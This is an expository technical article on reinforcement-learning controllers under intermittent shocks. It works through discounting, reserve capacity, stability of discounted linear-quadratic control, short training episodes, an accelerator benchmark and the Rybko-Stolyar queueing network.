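# Short-term gains versus system-wide stability in reinforcement-learning controllers under intermittent shocks

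## What does a learned controller maximise, and what counts as a shock?

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. The controller observes a system, acts on it and receives a numerical reward, and over many repetitions it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have trained such controllers for computer clusters, traffic signals and queueing networks. Operators of these systems usually want high throughput, meaning useful work completed per unit of time, such as jobs served or trips finished. They also want the system to come through shocks, which are abrupt changes in demand, capacity or dynamics that arrive at irregular times. These goals can conflict because unused capacity, stock or slack costs money or output in calm times but absorbs the next shock.

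Suppose a web service receives 700 requests a second in calm times, and each server can handle 100. A controller rewarded for keeping servers busy switches on seven and fills them all. Demand then jumps to 900 requests a second. Two more servers could handle the increase, but they take three minutes to start, and by then 36,000 requests are waiting. Running nine servers from the start would have prevented the backlog but left two idle on every calm day.

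Liu, Farkiani and colleagues (2026), in *BACC*, measured this trade-off on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. Its built-in autoscaler adds and removes copies of a program to keep processor use near a fixed target. Their test allowed a violation rate of up to 5% for the service's performance standard. With the same processor target, the autoscaler's violation rate was 1.94% on a regular load and 9.72% on a bursty one. The autoscaler follows a fixed rule and does not learn, so the difficulty is not specific to reinforcement learning. Caution can also waste capacity. In their simulations, a fixed safety margin met the standard but left between 42% and 100% of the permitted violations unused, and they cite an industry report on more than 2,100 organisations whose Kubernetes clusters used, on average, only 10% of their processor capacity.

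### State, action, reward and return

The standard vocabulary comes from Sutton and Barto's textbook, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Time runs in steps.

- The **state** Sₜ is what the controller observes at step t, for instance the queue lengths and the number of servers running.
- The **action** Aₜ is what it does in response, such as starting a server.
- The **reward** Rₜ₊₁ is the single number that follows one step later.
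- The **policy** π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. A trained controller is a policy.
- The **return** is the weighted sum of all later rewards, Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …
- The **discount factor** γ, a number from 0 to 1, multiplies the weight of a reward once for each further step of delay. At γ = 0.9 an extra 20 steps of delay cut the weight to 12%, at γ = 0.99 to 82%.

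In one of the chapter's examples, the reserve is the battery of a robot that collects empty cans. Searching finds more cans than waiting does but drains the battery. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery dies, someone has to rescue the robot, and the robot receives a reward of −3. Searching with a full battery carries no immediate penalty, but the robot may begin the next step with a low charge. That risk affects the return only if the return gives weight to later steps.

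A cluster or a road network has no natural last step, so a common measure of performance is the **long-run average reward**, ρ(π) = lim E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T] / T as T grows without limit. *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning* (2020) describes it as the reward per step once the system reaches its steady state, and notes that the limit exists when the policy stays fixed and the system has finitely many states. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) scores its controllers by average reward but trains them on discounted return. The two objectives agree if the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the problem and, according to *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019), nobody can determine it in advance.

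The system-wide objective covers the whole system over its whole life, including its behaviour during and after shocks. The reward is a designer's stand-in for that objective, so maximising it does not necessarily achieve what the operator wants. In the autoscaler of *Learning to Remember* (2026), the reward is a weighted sum with weights of 0.55 for meeting latency targets, 0.25 for resource efficiency and 0.12 for the share of successful requests, plus a term for stability. The efficiency term is meant to prevent chronic over-provisioning. The designers also considered rewarding agreement with a demand forecast, but decided against it because that would have penalised the spare capacity a cluster needs while demand is rising. Small design choices like these determine whether the reward penalises holding a reserve.

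### Two meanings of "greedy"

In everyday use, and in most of computer science, a greedy procedure takes whatever gives the largest immediate gain. A controller that is greedy in this sense picks the action with the highest expected immediate reward r(s, a), and so depletes reserves. Setting γ = 0 produces this behaviour, and a very low γ produces much the same.

Papers on reinforcement learning also call a policy "greedy" if it picks the action with the highest learned value Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Q already includes later rewards, so a greedy controller can maximise expected long-run reward, with no special weight on good or bad luck. Sutton and Barto's chapter explains that, given exact optimal values, a one-step comparison yields the best long-term action. In papers that report deploying "the greedy policy", the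 phrase usually means that random exploration was switched off, which does not imply that the controller is short-sighted.

### Stability

A queue is stable if it keeps returning to a moderate length. *Instability in Stochastic and Fluid Queueing Networks* gives the exact condition. Let Q(t) be the list of queue lengths at time t and ‖Q(t)‖ its overall size. The network is stable if there is a bound b such that, from any starting lengths, the time τ until ‖Q(t)‖ ≤ b has a finite expectation, E[τ] < ∞. Certain return is not enough, because if work arrives at random and, on average, exactly as fast as a single server can finish it, the queue will empty with probability one but the expected time until it does is infinite.

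Dai and Gluzman (2020), in *Queueing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to control policies and note that an unstable policy has an infinite long-run average cost. Pavse, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces*, define stability as having a finite long-run average cost. They distinguish it from optimality, which requires the lowest possible average cost. Stability is therefore a weak requirement, and a queue that averages ten thousand jobs meets it as well as one that averages ten.

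Control theory can use a stricter definition of stability for deterministic systems, in which the current state and action determine the next state exactly. Under this definition, the state should return to its target after a disturbance. If the controller halves the deviation at every step, xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ, a deviation of 8 shrinks to 1 in three steps and keeps shrinking. A queue with random arrivals can never settle this way because each new arrival disturbs it again, so the queueing definition requires only that it repeatedly return to a bounded region.

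### Shocks as changes in a hidden condition

A shock changes the model of the environment, whereas ordinary randomness, such as one request arriving a little early, is already part of that model. Amiri and Magnússon (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, formalise such changes by adding a hidden condition E to the environment. Each value e has its own transition probabilities pₑ(s′ | s, a) and rewards rₑ(s, a). A shock is a random jump from one value to another, say from "normal demand" to "surge", and the controller sees only the ordinary state.

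They prove that, in the long run, a system of this kind is equivalent to one fixed environment that averages the conditions, weighted by how often each occurs. They also prove that Q-learning, a basic algorithm that estimates Q from experience, converges to the best policy for this average. A controller trained this way can learn a sensible general level of caution, but it cannot be more cautious just before a surge than on any other day unless the observed state contains some warning.

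Papers differ somewhat on how much the controller can work out about the hidden condition. Amiri and Magnússon show that in the worst case no method of guessing it from past states and actions does better than chance. Their proof builds a system in which the condition leaves no trace in the observed states, whereas a real surge soon lengthens the queues. In *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context* (2022), each condition holds for a random length of time and then changes abruptly, and the controller has to recognise the change from the transitions and rewards it observes. This seems more realistic for a service cluster, but the controller recognises a shock only after it has begun, so the reserve must already be in place.

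Shocks differ in how long they last. Suppose a server finishes one job per step and normally receives 0.8. A surge to 1.2 that lasts 50 steps leaves about ten extra jobs, which the server then works off. If the surge is permanent, the queue keeps growing by 0.2 jobs per step and no scheduling rule can make it stable, so the operator has to add capacity or turn work away. A reserve can absorb a temporary shock, but it only delays the effects of a permanent one. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) also distinguishes between abrupt changes, gradual drift and recurring conditions. A controller that copes with drift may still fail when conditions change abruptly.

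Whether a shock increases demand or reduces capacity also matters. If the same server slows to two thirds of a job per step while arrivals stay at 0.8, the ratio of work to capacity is 1.2, as in the surge. But a capacity shock can also remove the reserve, as when the spare servers are in the data centre that loses power.

Finally, some shocks depend on what the controller does. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the driver of a change passive if the change is independent of the controller's actions, as with a storm; active if the actions influence it, as when running machines hot makes a breakdown more likely; and hybrid if both occur. Even when the driver is passive, the controller can affect the damage. The autoscaler of Liu and colleagues cannot control the workload, but it controls how many copies are ready to serve it.

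### The reserve example

A small model can show when holding a reserve is worthwhile. At each step, the controller receives a reward of 10 if it runs at full load, or 8 if it holds a reserve. A shock arrives with probability p per step, whatever the controller does. If a shock hits while the system is at full load, all output stops for 20 steps, and further shocks during that time have no effect. If the system is holding a reserve, the shock does no harm.

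The controller that always holds a reserve averages 8 per step for any p. For the controller that always runs at full load, consider one cycle from restart to restart. It runs for 1/p steps on average before a shock and earns 10 in each of them, then earns nothing for 20 steps. The long-run average is

(10/p) / (1/p + 20) = 10 / (1 + 20p).

The general formula in *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control* (Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2017) gives the same result. It multiplies each reward by the long-run share of steps in which the controller earns it, and here the system is up for 1/(1 + 20p) of all steps.

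Full load and reserve break even when 10/(1 + 20p) = 8, which gives p = 0.0125, or one shock per 80 steps of running. Over those 80 steps, full load earns 2 more per step than reserve, for a total gain of 160. The 20-step outage cancels that gain, because reserve would have earned 8 per step during it, which is also 160.

| Shock probability p | Average steps of running before a shock | Average reward at full load | Average reward with a reserve |
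|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 200 | 9.09 | 8 |
| 0.0125 | 80 | 8.00 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 7.14 | 8 |

A farsighted controller that maximises the long-run average thus prefers to hold a reserve when the shock frequency p is above 0.0125, its switch point. A greedy controller has no switch point, because the immediate reward is 10 without a reserve and 8 with one, at any p. Discounting and risk aversion both move the switch point.

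Stability does not settle the choice between the two controllers, because the system comes back from every outage after 20 steps under either policy. The average does not always settle it either, since at p = 0.0125 both controllers have the same average, though one delivers a steady 8 and the other alternates between 10 and nothing. Run and Ding warn more generally that two controllers can have similar average returns while one recovers at once after a change and the other fails badly but does well in between. An operator who cannot tolerate 20 dark steps has a reason to prefer the reserve even when the averages are equal.

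The better choice also depends on whether shocks are independent of the controller. At p = 0.01, full load averages 8.33 and is the better choice. If running at full load doubles the chance of a shock to 0.02, the average drops to 7.14 and keeping the reserve is better. Someone who estimated p from records of a cautiously run system would miss this increase and wrongly choose full load.

At p = 0.005, running without a reserve is the right long-run choice if the operator wants to maximise average output, and it yields over 10% more than the cautious policy. A farsighted controller and a greedy one would therefore act the same way. At p = 0.02, running without a reserve is a mistake, but there is still a 36% chance of no shock in 50 steps, in which case the controller without a reserve produces 500, against 400 for the cautious policy. A short-term gain therefore doesn't show that a controller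 is at fault unless we also know how often shocks occur and how much damage they do.

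## Why can a policy that is optimal for its discounted reward destabilise the system?

In the reserve example with a shock probability of p = 0.02, holding the reserve yields more output in the long run, 8 per step against 7.14. A controller that maximises discounted return may still run at full load, even if training finds the exact optimum. Let V be the discounted value of always running at full load, counted from a step in which the system is up. The controller earns 10 at once. One step later the system is still up with probability 1 − p. With probability p a shock has stopped it, and it restarts after the 20-step outage, 21 steps from now. Therefore

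V = 10 + γ(1 − p)V + pγ²¹V, which gives V = 10 / (1 − γ(1 − p) − pγ²¹).

Keeping the reserve has a discounted value of 8/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 this is 80, compared with about 86.3 for running at full load. At γ = 0.99 it is 800, compared with about 735. The reserve becomes the better policy above about γ = 0.953. A controller trained at γ = 0.9 therefore runs at full load and loses 11% of long-run output. More training would not help, because full load is the best policy for its discounted reward.

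The same reasoning shows how discounting moves the switch point. Suppose the controller runs at full load for one step and then goes back to holding the reserve. It gains 2 immediately, but with probability p it loses 8 in each of the next 20 steps. The gain and the discounted loss balance when

2 = 8p(γ + γ² + … + γ²⁰).

| Discount factor γ | Discounted length of a 20-step outage | Switch point |
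|---|---|---|
| 1 (long-run average) | 20 | 0.0125 |
| 0.99 | 18.0 | 0.0139 |
| 0.95 | 12.2 | 0.0205 |
| 0.9 | 7.9 | 0.0316 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

The switch point reaches 1 at γ = 0.2. For any lower γ, the controller runs at full load even if every step of running brings a shock.

### The effective planning horizon

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ). Researchers use this number, called the effective planning horizon, as a rough measure of how many steps ahead a controller plans. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. In the reserve example, the preference flips at a horizon of about 21 steps, roughly the length of the outage. The weights fall gradually, so a reward that arrives exactly at the horizon still has a little over a third of the weight of an immediate one.

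The horizon is measured in steps, so its length in minutes depends on how often the controller acts. In the web service, a new server takes three minutes to start. If the controller acts every ten seconds, a reward three minutes away keeps 83% of its weight at γ = 0.99. If it acts every second, the same reward keeps only 16%. An engineer who speeds up the control loop without changing γ therefore makes the controller give less weight to later rewards.

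Foresight can disappear abruptly as the discount factor γ falls. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares two planning agents on tasks where they can accept a penalty to gather more observations before deciding. One agent values only reward, while the other also values information. At γ = 0.9 and 0.95, both were effectively myopic, and the second agent had no advantage. At γ = 0.99, the second agent's success rate was 7 percentage points higher on a diagnosis task and 22 points higher on a bandit task, the same pattern as without discounting. Gathering an observation is like building a reserve because both require a sacrifice now for a later benefit.

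### A discounted optimum that is unstable

In the reserve example a short horizon costs output but not stability. The outcome can be worse in a system that amplifies its own deviations. Let x be the deviation from a target and suppose that it doubles at each step unless the controller applies a correction u:

x′ = 2x + u, with a cost of x² + u² per step.

Control engineers usually minimise a cost, which is the same as maximising its negative. Problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs like this one are known as linear-quadratic control, and they have exact solutions. The lowest achievable discounted cost from x has the form V(x) = Px², where P is a positive number, and it satisfies

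Px² = min over u of [x² + u² + γP(2x + u)²].

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u + γP(2x + u) = 0, so the optimal correction is

u = −2γPx / (1 + γP).

With this correction the system follows

x′ = 2x / (1 + γP).

Putting the optimal u back into the cost gives the Riccati equation, which determines P:

P = 1 + 4γP / (1 + γP), or equivalently γP² + (1 − 5γ)P − 1 = 0.

The deviation shrinks only if 2/(1 + γP) is below 1, so γP must exceed 1. At the borderline γP = 1, the Riccati equation gives P = 1 + 4/2 = 3, so γ = 1/3. Since γP rises with γ, the optimal controller stabilises the system only if γ is above 1/3. Without discounting (γ = 1), the controller removes 62% of the deviation at every step.

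At γ = 0.2 the middle term of the quadratic vanishes and P = √5, about 2.24. The deviation is then multiplied by 2/(1 + 0.2√5) ≈ 1.38 at each step. Starting from 1, it exceeds 25 after ten steps and 600 after twenty. The discounted cost is still finite, at exactly √5. The squared deviation grows by a factor of 1.91 per step, but its discount weight falls to a fifth of its previous value, so each step contributes about 38% as much cost as the one before.

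The controller tolerates this growth because corrections are penalised immediately, while the damage comes later and is discounted. A rule u = −kx shrinks the deviation only if k > 1. With γ = 0.2, its discounted cost from x = 1 is (1 + k²)/(1 − 0.2(2 − k)²). For stabilising rules this is always above 2.5, at least 12% more than the optimum, so minimising discounted cost favours a rule that lets the deviation grow.

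### What a finite discounted cost proves

*Stabilization with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2016) explains the result with a change of variables. Let the scaled deviation be zₜ = γ^(t/2)xₜ. The discounted cost of x equals the undiscounted cost of z, and z follows the same dynamics as x except that every step multiplies it by an extra √γ. At γ = 0.2 this factor is 0.447, so z shrinks to 0.62 times its previous value at each step even though x grows to 1.38 times its previous value.

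Control theorists prove stability by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step until the system reaches its target, much as energy does in a system with friction. The optimal cost Pz² always falls along the path of z, but this proves stability only for the copy of the system shrunk by √γ. In the real system, Px² rises by 91% per step at γ = 0.2.

You, Molu and Abraham (2025), in *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?*, derive a continuous-time version and interpret discounting as equivalent to controlling a more stable system. *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a linear controller's discounted cost is finite exactly when the shrunk system is stable. A finite cost therefore shows only that deviations in the real system grow by a factor of less than 1/√γ per step. At γ =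 0.99, they can still grow by 0.5% per step and double in about 140 steps. If the reward per step has an upper and a lower limit, as throughput usually does, the discounted return is finite for every policy, so a finite return is not evidence of stability.

The shrunk system can also be useful in training. A learner that starts with an unstable system and no working controller has no finite cost to improve on. In the scalar example, doing nothing has a finite discounted cost if γ is below 1/4, so training can start there. *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* (2026) uses discounting in this way to find a stabilising controller. Training commonly raises γ in stages until it is close to 1. If it stops too early, the controller may be optimal for the current γ but still leave the system unstable.

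Economists and engineers have known for decades that discounted optimality can conflict with stability. Ku, Athans and Varaiya (1977), in *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle*, studied a system whose coefficients vary randomly from step to step. They computed a number m that rises with this uncertainty. Some linear controller can keep the average squared deviation bounded if m < 1, but a discounted optimum exists whenever m < 1/γ. When m is between 1 and 1/γ, an optimal rule exists even though no linear rule can stabilise the system. They advised analysing stability separately, which is still good advice. They also stated that optimality and stability do not conflict if the coefficients are known exactly. The scalar example contradicts this, since its coefficients are known and its optimum at γ = 0.2 is unstable.

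A learned controller can also be unstable because training converged to the wrong solution of the Riccati equation, and raising γ does not fix this. At γ = 1, the equation for the scalar example has two roots, P = 4.24 and P = −0.24. The second gives a controller under which the deviation grows by a factor of 2.6 per step. You et al. prove that for a linear system with n state variables, such equations have at least as many solutions as there are ways to choose n items from 2n. For ten variables that is at least 184,756 solutions, only one of which gives a stable system. They show that methods that learn a value function can converge to an unstable solution, and they prevent this by using a neural network that can represent only positive costs.

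### Raising γ can remove stability before restoring it

In the scalar example, every γ above a single threshold is safe. *Discounted LQR* (De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives a system with two state variables in which the optimal controller is stable for γ below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12 and stable again above 0.12. Without control, the system is barely stable, and deviations eventually shrink by 3% per step. At γ = 0 the controller does nothing, because any correction lowers the immediate reward, and the system settles by itself. At slightly higher γ, the controller makes corrections that increase the reward over the next few steps but destabilise the system. It gives later steps enough weight to avoid this only when γ is above 0.12.

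If the dynamics are known, an engineer can check stability directly by computing the eigenvalues of the controlled system. A learner often has only an estimate of the value function, so it would be useful to have a test based on that. Gaitsgory and colleagues supply one with a short proof. Let g be the cost of the current step. By definition V(x) = g + γV(x′), so V(x′) = (V(x) − g)/γ. The value falls from one step to the next if

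V(x) < g / (1 − γ).

To pass the test, the total discounted cost of recovering from any state must be less than the current step's cost multiplied by the effective horizon. The strict version uses the lowest possible step cost in each state and does not require knowing the controller. A looser version uses the step cost under the optimal controller.

Both versions of the test can fail for a stable system, because V can sometimes rise even when the system is stable. De Brusse and colleagues replace the test with a condition that does not require V to fall. In the scalar example, this condition is γ²P² + 1 − (1 − γ)P > 0. The table lists the discount factors that each test certifies as safe. A dash means no figure is available.

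| Test | Scalar example | Two-variable example of 2016 | Two-variable example of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict test on V | above 0.75 | above 0.846 | – |
| Looser test on V | above 0.333 | from 0.334 | from 0.97 |
| Relaxed condition (2025) | above 0.333 | – | from 0.30 |
| Actual stability | above 0.333 | from 0.312 | below 0.02 and above 0.12 |

The looser test is almost exact in the 2016 example but rejects most safe discount factors in the 2025 one. Failing such a test is therefore weak evidence of instability, although passing it proves stability if the value function is accurate. De Brusse and colleagues also derive a necessary and sufficient condition by adding a suitable quadratic term to V.

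Requiring stability may raise the discounted cost very little. For the discount factors at which their optimal controller was unstable, de Brusse and colleagues looked for the closest stabilising controller. Its discounted cost was less than 0.1% above the optimum, compared with at least 12% in the scalar example at γ = 0.2. Another of their design methods produced stabilising controllers with discounted costs up to 30% higher, so the increase depends on the method as well as the system.

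### Guarantees for discount factors close to 1

For nonlinear systems there is usually no formula for the threshold. *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) proves that a threshold exists under two assumptions. For any bounded set of starting states and any tolerance around the target, there is a threshold below 1 such that, for every γ above it, the optimal controller brings the state within the tolerance and keeps it there.

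The first assumption is that some sequence of actions can bring the system to its target at a limited total cost. The second, detectability, roughly means that the state cannot stay far from its target while the costs stay small. A reward that counts finished jobs and ignores the queue can violate detectability, because the queue may grow while output stays at its maximum, and the guarantee then fails for every γ.

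In *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues (2025) extend the result to random disturbances. As with a queue under random arrivals, the state cannot settle, so they prove recurrence instead, meaning the state keeps returning to a region around the target. They borrow the analogy of a robot walking on randomly rough ground, which eventually falls but until then keeps returning to certain postures. For γ close enough to 1, failure comes late on average, and until then the state returns near the region with high probability. The region is larger if the noise is stronger or the controller is only approximately optimal.

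In the theorem, the choice of γ depends on how far from the target the system may start. Once γ is fixed, a large enough shock may push the state so far that the guarantee no longer applies. The theorem also assumes that disturbances are independent from one step to the next. A surge that lasts for many steps meets this assumption only if the state includes a variable that records it.

### The case for a shorter horizon

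One reason to use a lower discount factor, even if a higher one is safer, is that long-horizon returns are noisier. In the reserve example at p = 0.02, suppose that a learner already knows the value of holding the reserve and tries single steps at full load to see whether they improve its return. At γ = 0.99 each trial gains 2, but one in fifty also brings a loss of about 144. The average result is −0.88 with a standard deviation of about 20, so the learner needs roughly 2,100 trials before the average is two standard errors below zero. At γ = 0.9 the loss is only 63 and about 580 trials are enough, but they lead to the wrong long-run policy.

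Practical algorithms can also break down at high discount factors. In *Reward Tweaking* (2020), the widely used TD3 algorithm failed once γ exceeded 0.99, even though the task had a finite length. The paper's method keeps the horizon short and learns a substitute reward that reflects later consequences earlier. At γ = 0.99, this raised the average score from about 3,200 to 3,400.

A second reason is that the controller's model may be wrong. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, separate the discount factor that defines success, γ_eval, from the one used for planning, γ. They consider a planner that estimates the transition probabilities from n samples of each action in each state and then acts as if the estimates were true. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss compared with the best policy is at most

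(γ_eval − γ)R_max / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R_max / (1 − γ)²) × √(log(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n).

Here R_max is the largest reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ under some transition model. The first part is the loss from short-sighted planning, which is zero when γ = γ_eval. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It grows with γ because small errors accumulate over a long plan and because more policies could be optimal. At γ = 0 the rewards alone normally determine the best policy, whereas near γ = 1 almost any policy is optimal for some set of transition probabilities. A long-horizon planner can therefore overfit by choosing a policy that fits the random variation in a small sample.

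They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states, two actions and γ_eval = 0.99. With 5 to 50 short records of experience, the best planning discount factor averaged no more than about 0.65 and rose with more data. Cross-validation, which tests each candidate γ on data held back from planning, came close to the best fixed choice at every sample size.

The reserve example shows how a short horizon can help. Suppose the true shock probability is 0.005, so running at full load is right. A record of 60 steps contains at least one shock about a quarter of the time. If it contains exactly one, the estimated probability is 1/60, or 0.017. A planner with γ = 0.99 has a switch point of 0.0139, so it wrongly holds the reserve, which reduces output by 12%. A planner with γ = 0.9 has a switch point of 0.0316, so it correctly runs at full load. But it would also run at full load if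 the true probability were 0.02, and that would be a mistake.

Low values like 0.65 should not be carried over to clusters or power grids. In the random problems of Jiang and colleagues, every action leads to one of five states drawn at random, so the effects of a mistake fade within a few steps. The effects of a depleted reserve last much longer. The formula also bounds the loss only loosely. For the reserve example with γ = 0.9 and γ_eval = 0.99, its first part alone allows a loss of 900, while the actual loss is 65.

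Later work has refined the argument without overturning it. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) again finds that intermediate discount factors work best with intermediate amounts of data, and *POMRL* (2022) finds that the best horizon lengthens as a learner gains data and prior knowledge. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) adds that a few states can make the required discount factor very high. The reserve example is similarly sensitive, since a γ of 0.953 is enough for the right long-run choice at p = 0.02, but about 0.996 is needed at p = 0.013. One response is to vary the horizon by state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) does this according to how much model error accumulates around each state, and reports more efficient learning. The drawback for rare shocks is that the model is probably least accurate in the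 states where foresight matters most.

Discounting can even increase the model error that a stability guarantee tolerates. Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, calculate how large an error their proof tolerates when a controller balances an inverted pendulum. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.95 removes almost half of the safety margin, but it also reduces the accumulated effect of model errors, and on balance the tolerated error increases. This is the largest error for which the proof guarantees stability, and it may be far from the error at which the pendulum would fall.

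### Short training episodes

A controller can be short-sighted even with γ = 1 if it trains in short episodes. Engineers often run a simulator for a fixed number of steps, add up the rewards and reset it, so the return excludes anything that would have happened later. Jiang and colleagues treat limiting planning depth as analogous to lowering the discount factor, and limiting episode length has much the same effect.

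In the reserve example at p = 0.02, full load earns an average undiscounted total of 166 over a 20-step episode that starts with the system running, and the reserve earns 160. Over 25 steps they are almost equal, at 200.2 and 200, and over longer episodes the reserve earns more. Training with episodes of 25 steps or fewer therefore favours full load, just as a discount factor below 0.953 does. Raising γ cannot correct this, because a shock near the end of an episode removes almost no reward, however the steps are weighted.

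A controller that observes the time remaining can learn to hold the reserve in a long episode until 12 steps are left, then switch to full load. The switch makes sense in a simulator that is about to reset, but it harms a system that keeps running. The remedy is to make episodes much longer than the slowest recovery, or to add an estimate of the final state's value when the simulator cuts an episode off.

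### Delayed consequences in a particle accelerator

In *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Greedy Optimisation for Delayed-Consequence Accelerator Control*, Hirlaender, Björkbom and colleagues compared greedy and farsighted control on a simulated electron beam line. Ten magnets steer the beam and ten monitors measure how far it strays from its path. An attempt succeeds if the average deviation falls below a set limit within 100 steps, and it ends early if the beam is lost.

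The greedy controller uses a linear model of how each magnet moves the beam. At every step it applies half the correction that would cancel the measured deviation. A second method, Bayesian optimisation, searches for good settings by treating each trial as a separate experiment. The third is a controller trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, at γ = 0.99, which takes the last five sets of readings as input.

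The benchmark has three main scenarios. In the first, each action takes effect three steps late. In the second, the magnets show hysteresis, so their field depends on earlier settings as well as the current one. In the third, a small push early in the line grows much larger downstream, and large pushes grow disproportionately.

| Scenario | Greedy | Bayesian optimisation | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
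| Delayed action | 92% | 48% | 100% |
| Hysteresis | 92% | 88% | 100% |
| Downstream amplification | 18% | 0% | 40% |

The greedy controller still succeeded 85% of the time in tests with delays of up to 12 steps, which Hirlaender and colleagues credit to its cautious half-size corrections. A greedy rule can thus be robust if it makes small enough changes. It also needs no training, whereas PPO needed 50,000 interactions for each of the first two scenarios and 500,000 for the third.

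A long horizon helped little without the right information. In a comparison with shorter training under hysteresis, PPO succeeded 82% of the time with five sets of readings but 42% with one. The success rate of a controller trained with fast monitors fell to 45% when three of the monitors became slow, while the greedy controller's stayed at 92%. With delay, hysteresis and amplification combined, PPO succeeded in 31% of attempts and the greedy controller in 20%.

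PPO may have achieved the largest gain, from 18% to 40%, because it planned further ahead or because it had learned more about how the beam line behaves. The greedy controller's linear model omits the disproportionate growth of large pushes, which PPO could learn from experience. Training the same PPO controller at γ = 0 would separate the two explanations, but the benchmark does not include that test.

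## How can finishing jobs quickly at each station choke the whole network?

In a network of stations where jobs pass from one queue to another, a greedy rule can make the backlog grow without limit, even if no shock arrives and every station has capacity to spare. The standard example is a network that Rybko and Stolyar published in 1992.

The network has two stations, A and B, with one server each. Eastbound jobs enter at A and leave from B, while westbound jobs enter at B and leave from A. Jobs of each type arrive at random, on average one per unit of time. A job needs an average of 0.1 units of service at the station where it enters and 0.6 at the station where it leaves. Each station therefore receives an average of 0.7 units of work per unit of time, a load of 70%.

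Each station has an entry queue and an exit queue. Suppose both stations serve their exit queue first and interrupt an entry job whenever an exit job arrives. A controller with γ = 0 would follow this rule if it received a reward of 1 for each job that left the network, because serving an entry job brings no immediate reward. The rule is also non-idling, or work-conserving, which means no server is idle while jobs wait at its station.

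### How the exit queues block each other

Start with 100 eastbound jobs in A's entry queue and nothing anywhere else, and follow the averages.

1. A has no exit jobs, so it serves its entry queue at 10 jobs per unit of time and clears it in about 11 units. B finishes only 1.67 jobs per unit of time, so about 93 jobs pile up in B's exit queue.
2. B works only on that exit queue. Westbound jobs keep arriving and wait at B's entry.
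3. B sends no westbound jobs to A, so A has only new eastbound arrivals to serve. Of the first 150 units of time, A works for 25 and is idle for 125.
4. At time 150, B's exit queue is empty, but 150 westbound jobs are waiting at its entry. B passes them quickly to A, and the same sequence begins in the other direction.

| Time | Eastbound jobs at A's entry | Westbound jobs at B's entry |
|---|---|---|
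| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 150 | 0 | 150 |
| 375 | 225 | 0 |
| 713 | 0 | 338 |
| 1,219 | 506 | 0 |

Each swing starts with 1.5 times as many jobs as the one before. One job of each type arrives per unit of time, so a swing that starts with N jobs of one type and lasts t units ends when all N + t jobs of that type have left. The exit station takes m units per job and finishes t/m jobs in this time, so N + t = t/m and t = Nm/(1 − m). During the swing, t jobs of the other type arrive, so the next swing starts with m/(1 − m) times as many jobs. At m = 0.6 this factor is 1.5.

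Williams (2010), in *On Stochastic Processing Networks*, gives an argument that covers random arrivals and service times without tracking the swings. A new exit job can reach A only while B is serving its entry queue, which B does only when its own exit queue is empty. The same is true with the stations reversed. If the network starts empty, the two exit queues therefore never hold jobs at the same time, and the stations together can complete at most 1 unit of exit work per unit of time. Exit work arrives at a rate of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the unfinished exit work grows by at least 0.2 per unit of time in the long run. At 0.6 units of work per job, that is one more job in the network every three units of time, which matches the growth in the table.

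Queueing theorists call such a pair of queues a virtual station. For general arrival rates λ and exit service times m, its load must be below 1:

λ(east) × m(east) + λ(west) × m(west) < 1.

Each real station must also be below full load. *Instability in Stochastic and Fluid Queueing Networks* covers two-station networks in general. It uses the largest load on any virtual station, which must be at most 1 if every non-idling rule is to be stable.

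Station utilisation alone does not determine whether the condition holds. If entry service took 0.3 and exit service 0.4, each station's load would still be 70%, but the virtual station's load would be 80% and each swing would be a third smaller than the last. Stability also depends on the order of service. Dieker and Shin (2018) prove in *From Local to Global Stability in Stochastic Processing Networks* that serving the entry queues first keeps a version of this network stable whenever both stations are below full load.

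### Why short measurements miss the growth

During the first swing, B is always busy and finishes 1.67 eastbound jobs per unit of time, although only one arrives. Its exit queue shrinks for most of the swing. A is idle most of the time and seems to have plenty of spare capacity. Someone who measured completions at B or utilisation at A would see no sign of overload. The swings also lengthen in proportion to the backlog, so any measurement window of fixed length eventually fits inside a single swing.

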